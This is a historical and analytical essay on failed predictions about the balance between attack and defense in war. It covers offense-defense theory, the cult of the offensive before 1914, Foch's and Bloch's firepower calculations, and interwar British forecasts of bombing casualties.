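# Failed predictions about attack and defense, from the cult of the offensive to cyber Pearl Harbor

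## What it means to predict the balance between attack and defense

The offense-defense balance is the amount of resources needed to attack successfully compared with the amount needed to defend successfully, in a given kind of conflict. Soldiers, officials and scholars have tried to predict it for more than a century, usually in response to a new technology such as the bomber, sonar, strong encryption, the computer network or, most recently, artificial intelligence. Many of the best-known predictions were wrong. About three months into the Second World War, the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, described the Western Front as a deadlock between equal forces, where whichever side attacked would lose too many men to continue the war. Almost everyone in the Allied governments agreed with him. The German army attacked in May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later.

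Daladier was clearly wrong, but it is harder to say whether he misjudged the weapons, how the German army would use them, or how his own army would.

### Two definitions and a ratio

The academic use of the term owes most to Robert Jervis, an American political scientist. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls Jervis's 1978 article the classic work on the topic. For Jervis, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the enemy's army and seize his land than to protect one's own. He split this idea into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces that already exist, it is better to strike first or to wait and absorb the blow.

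The cost of offsetting a dollar of offense determines whether an arms race dies out. Suppose it takes fifty cents of defense. If one state adds $100 million, its neighbor answers with $50 million, the first state answers that with $25 million, and the race dies out after the two have spent about $200 million between them. If it takes $1.50, the replies run to $150 million, $225 million, and $338 million, and they keep growing as long as each state keeps offsetting the other's last increase.

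Striking first matters most in a crisis. Van Evera gives the example of two states whose force ratio could shift, through a surprise attack, from 2 to 1 in one side's favor to 2 to 1 in the other's. If an attacker needs 3 to 1 to conquer anything, the attack is pointless because neither side can reach that ratio. If 1.5 to 1 is enough, the attack is very tempting because it reverses which side can conquer the other.

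Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 paper *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Suppose a country spends $10 billion on holding its border, and an invader would need $30 billion worth of forces to cross it and stay. The ratio is 3. If a new kind of artillery cuts the invader's cost to $20 billion, the ratio falls to 2. Attack has become a third cheaper but still costs twice as much as defense. A forecaster who says that a weapon "favors the attacker" may mean that it makes attack cheaper than before, which is true here, or that it makes attack cheaper than defense, which is false. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, and uses "offense dominant" only to mean that conquest is easier than usual.

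The ratio also separates the balance from wealth. An invader with $25 billion fails at a ratio of 3 and succeeds at a ratio of 2, but an invader with $60 billion succeeds at both. The richer invader's victory shows only that the ratio was no higher than 6.

Geography can change the ratio without any new weapon. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. Japan was then too weak to beat the American fleet far from Japanese shores, and the American fleet had no strong bases from which to attack Japan. The ratio also differs between kinds of conflict. In the summer of 1914, the armies of Europe planned to attack at once, while their navies faced submarines, mines and coastal guns and prepared to defend.

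### Tactical, operational and strategic

Military writers distinguish the tactical level (a single fight), the operational level (a campaign of many fights) and the strategic level (the whole war and what each side wants from it). At the tactical level, defenders usually have the advantage because they shoot from behind cover while attackers cross open ground.

An attacker can break through in a campaign even if defense is stronger in each fight. Suppose each side has twelve divisions on a front of six sectors, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win any one fight. The defender puts two divisions in each sector. The attacker spreads six divisions over five sectors and sends the other six to the remaining one, where he has the three-to-one advantage he needs. He breaks through there unless the defender notices the concentration and moves troops in time.

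The levels can also differ in other ways. An aggressor who seizes land early and digs in benefits from strong defenses himself, which is why Britain and France found it so hard to push the German army out of France after 1914. An attacker who wins every battle may still lose the war, because each advance lengthens his supply lines and ties down more troops as garrisons. And a government with purely defensive aims may decide that it has to attack. In 1799, the French Directory wanted to keep the Revolution's gains and saw no way to do so except by breaking up the coalition against it with an offensive.

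Van Evera uses "offense" only at the strategic level, to mean taking and holding territory. This definition suits land war but fits poorly with bombers or computer intrusions, which can do great harm without taking territory. A forecast about either needs to define a successful attack differently.

### Beliefs, weapons and how armies use them

Governments act on the perceived balance, meaning what decision-makers believe the offense-defense balance to be, even if fighting later proves them wrong. Van Evera argues that a false belief in easy conquest creates the same dangers as conquest that is actually easy, including preemptive attack, faster arms races and greater secrecy. After studying ancient China, and Europe and the United States since 1789, he concluded that the perceived balance affects the risk of war even more than the actual one. He also thinks people imagine an offensive advantage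 more often than one exists, but admits he cannot clearly explain why.

Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, traced how beliefs about the balance between attack and defense affected alliances. Before the First World War, governments that thought attack had the advantage bound themselves to their allies unconditionally. Before the Second World War, governments that trusted in defense left it to others to stop Germany. This suggests that a wrong prediction about the balance can do damage well before any fighting starts, but the evidence comes from only two wars on one continent, and Christensen and Snyder themselves tie the finding to Europe's checkerboard of neighbors and rivals.

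Officials do not always believe what they say about the balance. At the League of Nations disarmament conference in the early 1930s, American delegates argued that disarmament was urgent because tanks and mobile heavy artillery had given the advantage back to the attacker. Few others agreed, and the Americans may not have believed the claim themselves, though it looked far-sighted after 1940.

People also confuse a weapon with the way it is used. A machine gun slaughters men who walk toward it upright in a line, but the same gun is much less deadly to men who crawl from cover to cover while their own artillery keeps the gunner's head down. In *Military Power*, Biddle (2004) argues that force employment, meaning the tactics and organization with which an army uses its weapons, does as much to decide land battles as the size of the armies or the sophistication of their equipment.

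The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, summarizes Biddle's account of how analysts usually assess the balance between attack and defense. Political scientists have tended to ask whether a period's technology generally favors attackers or defenders. Operations researchers compare one state's tanks, aircraft and missiles with another's, regardless of who is attacking, and use the comparison in attrition equations. Judgments about doctrine, skill, morale and leadership form a separate, more subjective category. A forecaster can count tanks in peacetime but can only guess how well their crews will use them in combat.

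### From a device to a political result

In April 1903 Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, wrote that Russia could not use its superior numbers against any point vital to the British Empire as long as Afghanistan had few roads and no railways. The converse is a prediction about a technology: a railway across Afghanistan would shift the balance toward a Russian attack on India. This prediction has the same four links as every other prediction of its type.

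1. The device works as claimed. The line carries as many men and shells as the planners say.
2. It changes combat. Russian troops arrive at the frontier in numbers that the defenders cannot match.
3. Combat changes the campaign. The frontier gives way before reinforcements arrive from Britain.
4. The campaign changes the political result. Britain gives up something that it would otherwise have kept.

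Any link can fail. Floods might wash out the track, or the mountain passes might be too narrow for a larger army to use its numbers. Britain might have reserves close enough to hold, or might lose ground and still refuse to concede anything. If each of the four links has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. Engineers can test the device before a war, but evidence about the later links is much harder to get, and a forecaster who is rightly sure of his machine can easily become just as sure of the outcome.

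The links also break when people react to weapons and forecasts. Adversary adaptation means the changes an opponent makes in equipment, tactics or targets in response to a weapon or defense. A self-defeating forecast fails because people acted on it and so changed the outcome. If a warning like Balfour's had led Britain to block the railway, and this had prevented an invasion, the warning would have looked wrong. Britain and Russia settled their rivalry over Persia and Afghanistan by treaty in 1907, so nobody found out whether Balfour was right.

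A prediction can be wrong in direction, size, timing or mechanism. Daladier's was wrong in direction because he expected the attacker to fail, and the attacker won. A prediction is wrong in size when it identifies the favored side but misjudges the amount. Suppose someone expects new artillery to cut the ratio from 3 down to 1, but it falls only to 2.5. They were right that attack would get easier, but they will still be surprised when an attack by an equal army fails.

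Errors of timing often begin as accurate observations. Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck showed that attacking worked in the 1860s and in 1870, and observers assumed it would still work in a war more than forty years later. The balance can also shift within a war or even a single battle, so forecasters need to specify whether attack or defense will have the advantage, and when.

An error about mechanism is the easiest to miss, because the prediction looks correct if only the final result is scored. In 1939, British and French leaders expected, with little analysis, a long war in which shortages would wear Germany down and eventually undermine Hitler. Germany did lose a long war, but it lost to armies that invaded from east and west, years after France had fallen, and shortages at home never brought Hitler down.

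### Whether anyone can measure it

All these errors presuppose that a balance between attack and defense exists. Many scholars doubt that it does, or at least that anyone can identify it except by looking at who won. Van Evera's version draws the most criticism because he counts military technology, doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances as parts of the balance. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) surveys the objections. Richard Betts, Keir Lieber and others objected that a balance with so many components is impossible to measure, and that the theory's main claim, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, becomes a tautology.

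The fall of France shows why the objection matters. If the only evidence that conquest was easy in 1940 is that Germany conquered France, then "Germany won because the offense had the advantage" just restates the result. This reasoning is also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Jack Levy raised the measurement problem in 1984, and Christensen and Snyder, who rely on the concept of an offense-defense balance, acknowledge his point that the problem affects social scientists as well as policymakers.

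Lynn-Jones reports that James Fearon, Lieber and Biddle each tested whether some version of the balance could explain the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars, and concluded that it could not. At a Harvard conference in September 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter said it was time to give up on the theory.

In principle, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio avoids the circularity. Before any fighting, an analyst can look at the defender's forces and estimate what it would take to beat them and what that would cost. The estimate can then be tested against the war rather than derived from it. Critics replied that the ratio leaves out how each side reacts to the other and doesn't separate the balance from power and skill.

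The objection about skill seems harder to answer. If we calculate the ratio as though both sides used their forces as well as they could, the balance in 1940 may well have favored the defense, and France fell because its commanders made avoidable mistakes. If we calculate it from how the armies really fought, the balance that spring favored attack. Daladier was wrong about the outcome either way, but he was wrong about the balance only under the second definition, and we can't tell from the history of the campaign which definition to use.

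Those who still use the idea have mostly responded by claiming less for it. Lynn-Jones, who defends the approach and finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, would abandon the search for a single balance and accept that different balances may exist for the world, a region and a pair of states. Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, set out to repair the concept, which scholars had by then used to explain alliances, the structure of the international system and the First World War. Two decades later, Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asked whether a meaningful balance exists. Policy debates about a crisis in East Asia or a first move in cyberspace are full of the notion, as Blagden notes, so officials will make these judgments whether or not the theory is sound.

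The more modest version can still produce a usable forecast. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann (cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment) to drones in the defense of Taiwan. They argue that drones can help the defender by raising an invader's losses and complicating its supply, provided that Taiwan buys them at a sensible price, can keep producing them under pressure and adapts its doctrine to them. The claim is limited to one island and one class of weapon, and an observer can check Taiwan's procurement, factories and training against its conditions in peacetime. Those checks cannot settle whether enough drones would stop an invasion.

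## Faith in the offensive before 1914

Scholars of the offense-defense balance have studied the misjudgment European armies made before the First World War more closely than any other. The cult of the offensive was the belief, common in those armies, that attack was the stronger and morally superior form of war. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, later used the phrase himself and described the cult in his memoirs as somewhat irrational. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that this belief was a principal cause of the war. In his account, repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans grew more convinced that attackers had the advantage.

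### What the planners claimed

In Germany, Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up the plan for a war on two fronts, called attack the best defense, and Helmuth von Moltke, his successor as chief of staff, agreed. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a general and popular writer, thought modern conditions had strengthened the attacker, partly because armies were so large. Large armies are slow to move, he reasoned, so a defender needs longer to respond to an attack, and the attacker's advantage should grow as armies do. But the attacker has to move a large army too, often on foot through hostile country, while the defender can use his own railways.

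French leaders were at least as emphatic. Joffre said in 1912 that his army no longer knew any law but the offensive. Émile Driant, a member of the French parliament, predicted that the first great battle would decide the whole war. Joffre's second-in-command, General de Castelnau, said in 1913 that he could conquer Europe with 700,000 men.

British generals also believed in the offensive. W. G. Knox held that the defensive was never an acceptable role for a Briton, and R. C. B. Haking thought the offensive would win as surely as there was a sun in the sky. In 1909 the Russian war minister, V. A. Sukhomlinov, observed that Russia's enemies were preparing rapid and decisive blows, and concluded that Russia had to do the same. Even in neutral Belgium, some officers wanted to attack because they feared that the great powers would otherwise ignore them.

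These men's claims differed. Bernhardi accepted that defense was the stronger form of fighting, and claimed superiority for the offensive only in the conduct of a war as a whole. Machine guns strengthened defense at the tactical level, so they don't refute him on their own. They are much stronger evidence against officers who thought that courage could carry infantry through defensive fire. Captain Georges Gilbert, a French military writer, claimed that attacking doubled the energy of the troops, and British officers argued that modern conditions had made morale more important than ever. They were right that morale mattered, since heavy fire forces soldiers to spread out beyond their officers' control, where they must be willing to advance without being driven, but this doesn't show that morale was enough.

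Some of Van Evera's German quotations need care because they come from wartime collections whose compilers had every reason to pick the most alarming lines. A line from August von Keim, the founder of the German Army League, comes from *Conquest and Kultur*, which the United States government printed in 1917, while at war with Germany. Others come from *501 Gems of German Thought*, published in London in 1916. The statements by Schlieffen and Moltke come from later scholarly editions and studies, so the evidence about what the General Staff said is better than the evidence about what ordinary Germans believed.

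### What two recent wars had shown

In December 1899, during the Boer War, British infantry attacked Boer riflemen in trenches at Magersfontein and Colenso. The Boers had magazine rifles and smokeless powder, so the attackers could seldom see who was shooting at them. At Colenso, the British lost more than 1,100 men and ten guns, while the Boers lost about forty men.

But in February 1900, Lord Roberts sent cavalry around the Boer positions, relieved the besieged town of Kimberley and trapped about 4,000 Boers at Paardeberg. By June, he was in Pretoria. An officer could reasonably conclude that the frontal attacks had been badly conducted and that a better-run offensive had worked. He could also dismiss the Boers as an unusual enemy, since they were mounted farmers who shot well and held long, thin lines on open grassland. Van Evera is right that the British army rejected defensive strategies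 despite its experience in South Africa, but that experience included successful offensives as well as defeats like Colenso.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was harder to dismiss. Two large conscript armies fought in Manchuria with machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing artillery, while officers from the European armies watched. At Nanshan, in May 1904, Japanese infantry took a hill defended by trenches and barbed wire in a day, losing several times as many men as the Russians. At Port Arthur, Japan lost close to 60,000 killed and wounded in repeated assaults on the fortress before the garrison surrendered in January 1905. It lost about 70,000 more at Mukden, where the Russians retreated after nearly three weeks of fighting.

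The casualties of the Russo-Japanese War could be read as a warning against attacking trenches, but the Japanese had attacked and won, while the Russians had mostly waited in their trenches and lost. Many European officers gave more weight to the result and attributed the victory to Japanese morale. This was a reasonable reading of the war. The officers knew about the losses and thought that a nation with enough determination could bear them.

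They gave too little weight to the conditions that had made those losses bearable. The Russian commander, Aleksei Kuropatkin, retreated from Liaoyang while much of his line was still holding, and he depended on a single railway thousands of miles long. The Japanese were also able to threaten his flanks at both Liaoyang and Mukden. Even so, Japan was so short of men and money by the spring of 1905 that it asked the American president to arrange peace talks. An army that attacked the same way against a steadier opponent, on a front with no open flank, might have suffered the same losses without winning.

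### Foch's arithmetic

Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and commanded the Allied armies in 1918, tried to prove that better firearms help the attacker. His book *The Principles of War* begins the argument with the Alma, a Crimean War battle in which French troops climbed steep slopes and beat a Russian army. Foch thought that the umpires of a peacetime exercise would have awarded the battle to the Russians because of the ground. He argued that people who study war in peacetime pay too much attention to what they can measure, such as slopes and hits on a target, and so return to the defensive after every improvement in weapons. France's defeat in 1870 seemed to support him. He quoted a German general, Colmar von der Goltz, who wrote that the French had ruined their army's spirit by putting their faith in new rifles and a strict defensive.

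Foch then offered what he called a mathematical demonstration. He supposed that 2,000 men attack 1,000, and compared how many bullets each side would fire per minute with a slow rifle and with a fast one. The table gives his figures, with the ratio added in the last column.

| Shots per rifle per minute | Bullets from 1,000 defenders | Bullets from 2,000 attackers | Attackers' surplus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
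| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 to 1 |

The attackers' surplus rises from 1,000 bullets to 10,000, and Foch concluded that their superiority in fire grows quickly as rifles improve. But the surplus grows only because he subtracts the defenders' bullets from the attackers'. The attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders with either rifle, so their relative superiority stays the same, while the fire they face becomes ten times heavier.

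That matters because attackers have to cross open ground, and a faster-firing rifle doesn't shorten the time this takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2,000 men have to cover 600 meters at 100 meters a minute, that they can't shoot while they move, and that one in fifty of the defenders' bullets hits a man. With the slow rifle, the defenders fire 6,000 bullets in six minutes and hit 120 men, so 1,880 attackers reach the trench. With the fast rifle, the defenders fire 60,000 bullets and hit 1,200 men, so only 800 attackers reach the trench, where they are outnumbered.

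Foch knew that the approach had become more dangerous and conceded that attackers would have to advance more carefully. In *Des principes de la guerre*, the French edition of the same work, Foch (1911) noted that attackers now had to start five or six kilometers from the enemy's position and would suffer badly on the way. He inferred that they needed many men, because enough had to survive to strike at the end. This answer is coherent, but it means that better weapons had made attacks deadlier for the attacker, the opposite of what the arithmetic was meant to prove.

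Van Evera describes Foch's calculation as an argument about the machine gun, but the example includes only rifles. Machine guns would have weakened Foch's case, because in 1914 they were heavy and much easier to fire from a prepared position than to carry forward.

Foch's stronger argument was that an attacker can choose where to concentrate his rifles and guns. If his artillery keeps nine defenders in ten from firing during the six minutes in the illustration, the number of defensive bullets falls from 60,000 back to 6,000. The attackers then lose no more men than they did when defenders had the old rifle. So the outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker can suppress the defender's fire, which the calculation leaves out.

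### Bloch's forecast

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune in railways, reached the opposite conclusion from Foch. According to *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he read all the military literature he could get, consulted staff officers from several armies and paid for his own firearms tests on military training grounds. He published his findings as a serial in 1893 and 1894 and later in several volumes. In *Is War Now Impossible?*, an English abridgment with an 1899 introduction by the journalist W. T. Stead, he argued that a war between the great powers had become impossible for military, economic and political reasons.

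Bloch and Foch also disagreed about what officers should study. Foch wanted them to study Napoleon, while Bloch told Stead that if he had a son preparing for a military career, he would not let him read any book on tactics more than fifteen years old.

Much of Bloch's data came from tests and estimates by military specialists. One of them, a Professor Gebler, rated rifles relative to the German Mauser of 1871, which he set at 100. The French rifle of the 1890s scored 433, the German one 474 and a new American one 1,000. Bloch also used a French officer's estimate that artillery had become twelve to fifteen times as powerful since 1870. Bloch calculated from Prussian figures that 10,000 men advancing 2,200 yards against a fortified position would meet 275,000 bullets and shell fragments, of which 10,330 would hit, slightly more than one per man.

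Bloch knew that such calculations could give implausible results. When he multiplied the artillery losses of 1870 by the improvement in guns, he got losses larger than any army could be. He kept the figure for its "theoretical value". He also had some evidence from combat in the recent civil war in Chile, where companies with modern rifles had each put 82 enemies out of action, compared with 34 for companies with older rifles. And he had a good reply to those who said that frightened men would miss. A soldier in a trench could rest his rifle on the earth, hold it level and fire without aiming, and the bullet would endanger anyone in its path for 660 yards.

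Later writers often credit Bloch with the claim that entrenched men would have a fourfold advantage, but he told Stead that an attacker would need to outnumber the defenders by at least eight to one. Readers may have generalized from his example of an attack that fails at four to one. In his conversation with Stead, 100 men in a trench disable 336 of 400 attackers who cross 300 yards of open ground, leaving 64. In the main text, which uses figures from a Russian general named Skugarevski, the 400 start from 225 paces and 74 are left to attack with the bayonet.

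Skugarevski had also calculated the outcome of the two-to-one attack that Foch used. By his figures, a force twice as large as the defenders, starting from 800 paces, would have less than half its strength available after advancing 300. The attackers would therefore lose their superiority with 500 paces still to go.

Bloch estimated that a man in a trench exposes only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height. If hits fall in proportion, the 20,000 bullets from Foch's attackers do only as much harm as 2,500 fired at men in the open. The defenders fire 10,000 bullets at attackers who are in the open, so they have four times the effective fire despite being outnumbered two to one. This calculation combines the two men's numbers only to illustrate the effect of cover, and it assumes that the attackers stay upright.

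Bloch used his figures to predict the nature of combat remarkably well. He said that everybody would be entrenched in the next war and that the spade would be as indispensable as the rifle. He expected wire obstacles, a belt of ground between the armies that nobody could cross, and battles that lasted for days without a clear winner. He also expected officers to die at a higher rate than their men. Since neither army could reach the other, the war would become a contest of endurance, which he thought would be decided by how long people at home could keep feeding and supplying the front. By the end of 1914, lines of trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea.

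Bloch was less reliable about weapons, so he was right about the stalemate partly for the wrong reasons. He expected rifle calibers to shrink to about 3 millimeters, which would let each soldier carry 575 cartridges, but armies went to war in 1914 with rifles of roughly 6.5 to 8 millimeters. He thought the magazine rifle mattered more than the machine gun. He also assured Stead that armies would not run short of ammunition, but all the main armies were short of shells within months of the war's outbreak.

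Bloch qualified his most famous claim, that war had become impossible. He didn't deny that governments could start a great war. When Stead pressed him, he said that no modern state could end one by defeating its enemy in battle, and that even the winner would see its resources destroyed and its society break up. War was impossible "except at the price of suicide". His warning had merit, since three of the empires that went to war in 1914, the Russian, the German and the Austro-Hungarian, had collapsed by the end of 1918.

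But Bloch's forecast was wrong about the winners. Britain and France borrowed, rationed, converted their factories and fought for more than four years without social collapse, and the Allied armies beat the German army in the field. Bloch had doubted that anyone could direct and feed ten million men, but the belligerents mobilized more than sixty million over the course of the war. He had carefully estimated the destructive power of new weapons but had made no comparable allowance for governments' ability to keep a war going.

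Bloch also expected governments to see that such a war was pointless and to avoid it. According to 1914-1918-online, his work interested intellectuals and helped prompt the Hague peace conference of 1899, but military circles were reserved about it. The Russian War Ministry's experts recommended it to staff officers, and Bloch recalled that they objected strongly only to his claim that the bayonet was obsolete.

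### From August 1914 to the return of movement

The French army's first attacks went much as Bloch would have expected. By the end of August 1914, after less than two weeks of real fighting, the army had suffered just over 210,000 casualties, including 4,778 officers, a tenth of its officers. These figures come from *Unjustly Accused*, an article that defends Foch against the accusation that he was responsible. It also quotes Charles de Gaulle, then a young officer, who concluded that "not all the courage in the world could withstand this fire" after watching officers let themselves be killed standing upright while bugles sounded the charge.

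Foch's defenders have a case, because his book told attackers to bring superior fire to a chosen point and to advance with care, and the charges that de Gaulle saw did neither. The losses are also a poor measure of how attack fares against defense in general, because the German army was advancing too, and many of the August battles began when two moving armies collided. The German offensive failed as well in September, when the French and British stopped it at the Marne with a counterattack.

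For more than three years after that, neither side could turn a local success in the west into a breakthrough. The front began to move again on March 21, 1918, when the German army attacked near Saint-Quentin. It advanced as much as 40 miles in about two weeks. On August 8, the Allies attacked near Amiens and gained up to eight miles in a day. Defenders had far more machine guns in 1918 than in 1914, so a decline in defensive firepower can't explain the attackers' success.

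The change was largely in how armies used their troops and weapons. Gunners had learned to aim from maps and calculations, without the ranging shots that used to give an attack away. They fired short, intense bombardments to stun the defenders and keep them under cover, rather than spending days trying to destroy every trench. Infantry advanced in small groups with their own light machine guns and went around strongpoints. The Allies added tanks and aircraft. Bloch had concluded that artillery would not help attackers much because he assumed that both sides would have equally good guns and would destroy each other's. He overlooked that an attacker could secretly concentrate guns in one sector, as Foch's principle of concentration would suggest.

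The return of movement in 1918 doesn't prove Foch right, because more than tactics had changed since 1914. Russia's withdrawal freed German divisions for the spring attacks, and by August the German army was exhausted while American troops were arriving in large numbers. The March offensive also outran its guns and supplies and ended without a decisive result. Still, the same basic weapons had supported both deadlock and movement, so neither "firepower favors the attack" nor "firepower favors the defense" was a safe prediction for the whole war.

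### Why so many armies planned to attack

All the major armies of the continent planned to attack, which is strange if defenders had such an advantage in 1914. Van Evera argues that soldiers and civilians shared a set of myths that extended well beyond the battlefield. Many Germans believed that other states would join a strong aggressor or stay out of his way. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, thought the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to protect France, and Moltke hoped Belgium would come to terms once it saw how serious the situation was. Instead, Belgium fought and Britain declared war. Popular Darwinism, the idea that nations were in a struggle in which the weak disappeared, also made conquest look natural and feasible.

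Van Evera finds the effects of this faith in the crisis of July 1914, when leaders treated small delays as disasters. Joffre warned the French cabinet that once Germany had begun to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it waited to call up reservists. Moltke urged Austria to mobilize because every hour of delay made things worse. Such fears make sense mainly for leaders who think the enemy can exploit a delay. The German plan also called for an immediate strike at the forts of Liège in Belgium, which left little time between mobilization and war. Van Evera admits that the evidence about motives is patchy and that he has to infer some of them from circumstances.

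Jack Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in a body of work that includes *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* that offensive plans suit military organizations. An army that intends to attack can claim more money and prestige, and it can follow its own timetable instead of waiting to react to the enemy's. In France, many republican politicians distrusted the professional officer corps and wanted to rely on short-service conscripts and reservists. Officers generally thought such men were fit only for defense, so a doctrine of immediate attack was also an argument for keeping a professional army.

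A dispute in 1911 supports Snyder. General Victor Michel, who would have commanded the French army in a war, expected a wide German sweep through Belgium and proposed a defensive deployment that used reservists in the front line. His colleagues rejected the plan, and the government replaced him with Joffre. The German sweep came three years later. But armies always have these interests, and they haven't always planned to attack. Snyder therefore has to rely on the state of civil-military relations in each country to explain why the preference for attack became so strong when it did.

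Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, objected in 1986 that both accounts made the offensive plans look more irrational than they were. Governments had allies to protect. If Germany had stayed behind its western defenses, France could have done little for Russia without attacking, and if Russia had waited behind its own frontier, Germany could have sent most of its army against France. The French therefore pressed Russia to promise an early offensive, and in August 1914 two Russian armies invaded East Prussia before they were fully ready. The Germans destroyed one of them at Tannenberg. But Moltke had already sent two corps east from France, so they missed the battle of the Marne.

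Sagan's argument explains why a government might choose to attack even if it knew that defending was easier. It doesn't explain the claims about morale, or why French infantry attacked as they did. Belgium also fits the argument poorly, because it was neutral and had no ally to rescue, yet some of its officers, influenced by French ideas, wanted an offensive. Van Evera can reply that belief in the offensive helped produce the alliances, as Christensen and Snyder's work suggests. If so, the belief and the alliances reinforced each other, and it is hard to say which came first.

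### Whether German leaders expected a long war

All of this assumes that leaders misjudged what war would be like, but *The New History of World War I* (Lieber 2007) argues that German leaders did not. On his reading of newly available evidence, they provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Lieber also argues that they had no bold plan for a quick victory, didn't attack out of fear that their enemies would move first, and didn't misjudge modern military technology. His argument matters greatly for offense-defense theory, because scholars developed the theory largely with this war in mind and have often used the war to test it.

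There is good evidence that German military leaders were familiar with the prospect of a long war. Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, thought by the end of his life that a future war might last for years, and Bloch quoted him saying so. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* reports that German military leaders disagreed about whether a short war was achievable, and that the younger Moltke eventually became convinced that the war would be long regardless of how Schlieffen's plan turned out.

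The same account fits less well with the claim that there was no plan for quick victory. It describes a powerful offensive meant to end the war in the west as soon as possible, so that the whole field army could turn east. Schlieffen was convinced France would fall within a few weeks. In July 1914, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to beat France in four weeks. In August, the Kaiser told departing troops they would be home before the leaves fell.

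Some of this conflict is only apparent. A ruler's farewell to his soldiers is weak evidence of what his staff believed. An officer could also expect to defeat France in a month and then fight Russia and Britain for years. He would have foreseen a long war but still overestimated the opening attack. Germany's preparations suggest something similar. It went to war without large reserves of food or the nitrates it needed for explosives, which is odd for a government sure of a long war. However, departments often fail to prepare for the future when they disagree about it.

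Snyder replied to Lieber in an exchange titled *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). Historians have not settled the question of motive since. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Dale Copeland argued that Germany wanted a continental war because this might be its last good opportunity to fight one before Russia became too strong. Marc Trachtenberg saw similar thinking in Paris and Saint Petersburg. Stephen Schuker thought Germany's fear of Russia had little basis, while Jervis, who introduced the forum, found the fear not unreasonable.

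Copeland's version shows how a leader could expect a long war and still choose one out of fear. If he thinks he will lose a war in 1917, he may choose a terrible one in 1914, even if he has no fear of being attacked that week. He may have judged the machine gun correctly but misjudged the danger he was trying to escape. Jervis also points out that the argument over responsibility would look very different if the war had ended quickly, which is a reason to be careful about hindsight.

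If Lieber is right, the German decision was a gamble by people who understood the likely losses, and it should not count as a failed prediction about weapons. But his claim is about German leaders. A French officer who accepted Foch's arithmetic had made a mistake that he could have found by checking the calculation.

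## The bomber between the wars, 1917 to 1945

Like Foch, Stanley Baldwin supported a prediction about war with a calculation. Baldwin, a senior cabinet member who had twice been Britain's prime minister, told the House of Commons in a disarmament debate on November 10, 1932, that "the bomber will always get through". He said any town within reach of an airfield could be bombed in the first five minutes of a war.

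Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, based this claim on the size of the sky. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defenders would have to divide the air around a city into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. He asked his listeners to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog, and to work out how many fighters it would take to have much chance of catching a few bombers inside it. He gave no answer, but we can estimate one. A pilot who can see a quarter of a mile in every direction through haze can watch about 0.065 cubic miles at a time, so watching the whole sector would take about 1,500 pilots. In clear air, with a view of one mile, it would take about 24.

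The defenders also had too little warning. Observers on the ground could report bombers only once they saw or heard them, and fighters of the time needed about a quarter of an hour to climb to 20,000 feet. Baldwin concluded that the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He thought countries should abolish their air forces, but he couldn't see how to stop governments from turning airliners into bombers.

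Baldwin's phrase is now the standard summary of what people feared in the 1930s, but British newspapers of the time didn't quote it widely, according to Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019). Officials' private estimates are better evidence of how seriously the government took the danger.

### From sixteen raids to 600,000 deaths

*Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces the government's casualty estimate to a few German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, had figures for sixteen night raids by airplanes, which killed 270 people and injured 818. It believed that the bombers had dropped 21 tons, which works out at 52 casualties per ton. It rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. The Air Staff could instead have used the 121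 casualties per ton from two daylight raids, or the 16 per ton averaged over the whole country, which included airship raids and places much less crowded than London.

Titmuss's chapter *The Expected Consequences* lists the faults in this multiplier. The official history of the air war later put the weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons. The casualties included 130 people hit by anti-aircraft shells and 28 who died or were hurt in a rush for a shelter. With those corrections, the ratio falls to about 38 casualties per ton. A more basic fault was that officials used the same ratio however many bombs they expected. As people died, went to hospital or left the city, each new ton would have fallen on fewer people. By 1937, most senior officials in the civil departments didn't know where the number had come from, but their departments still used it.

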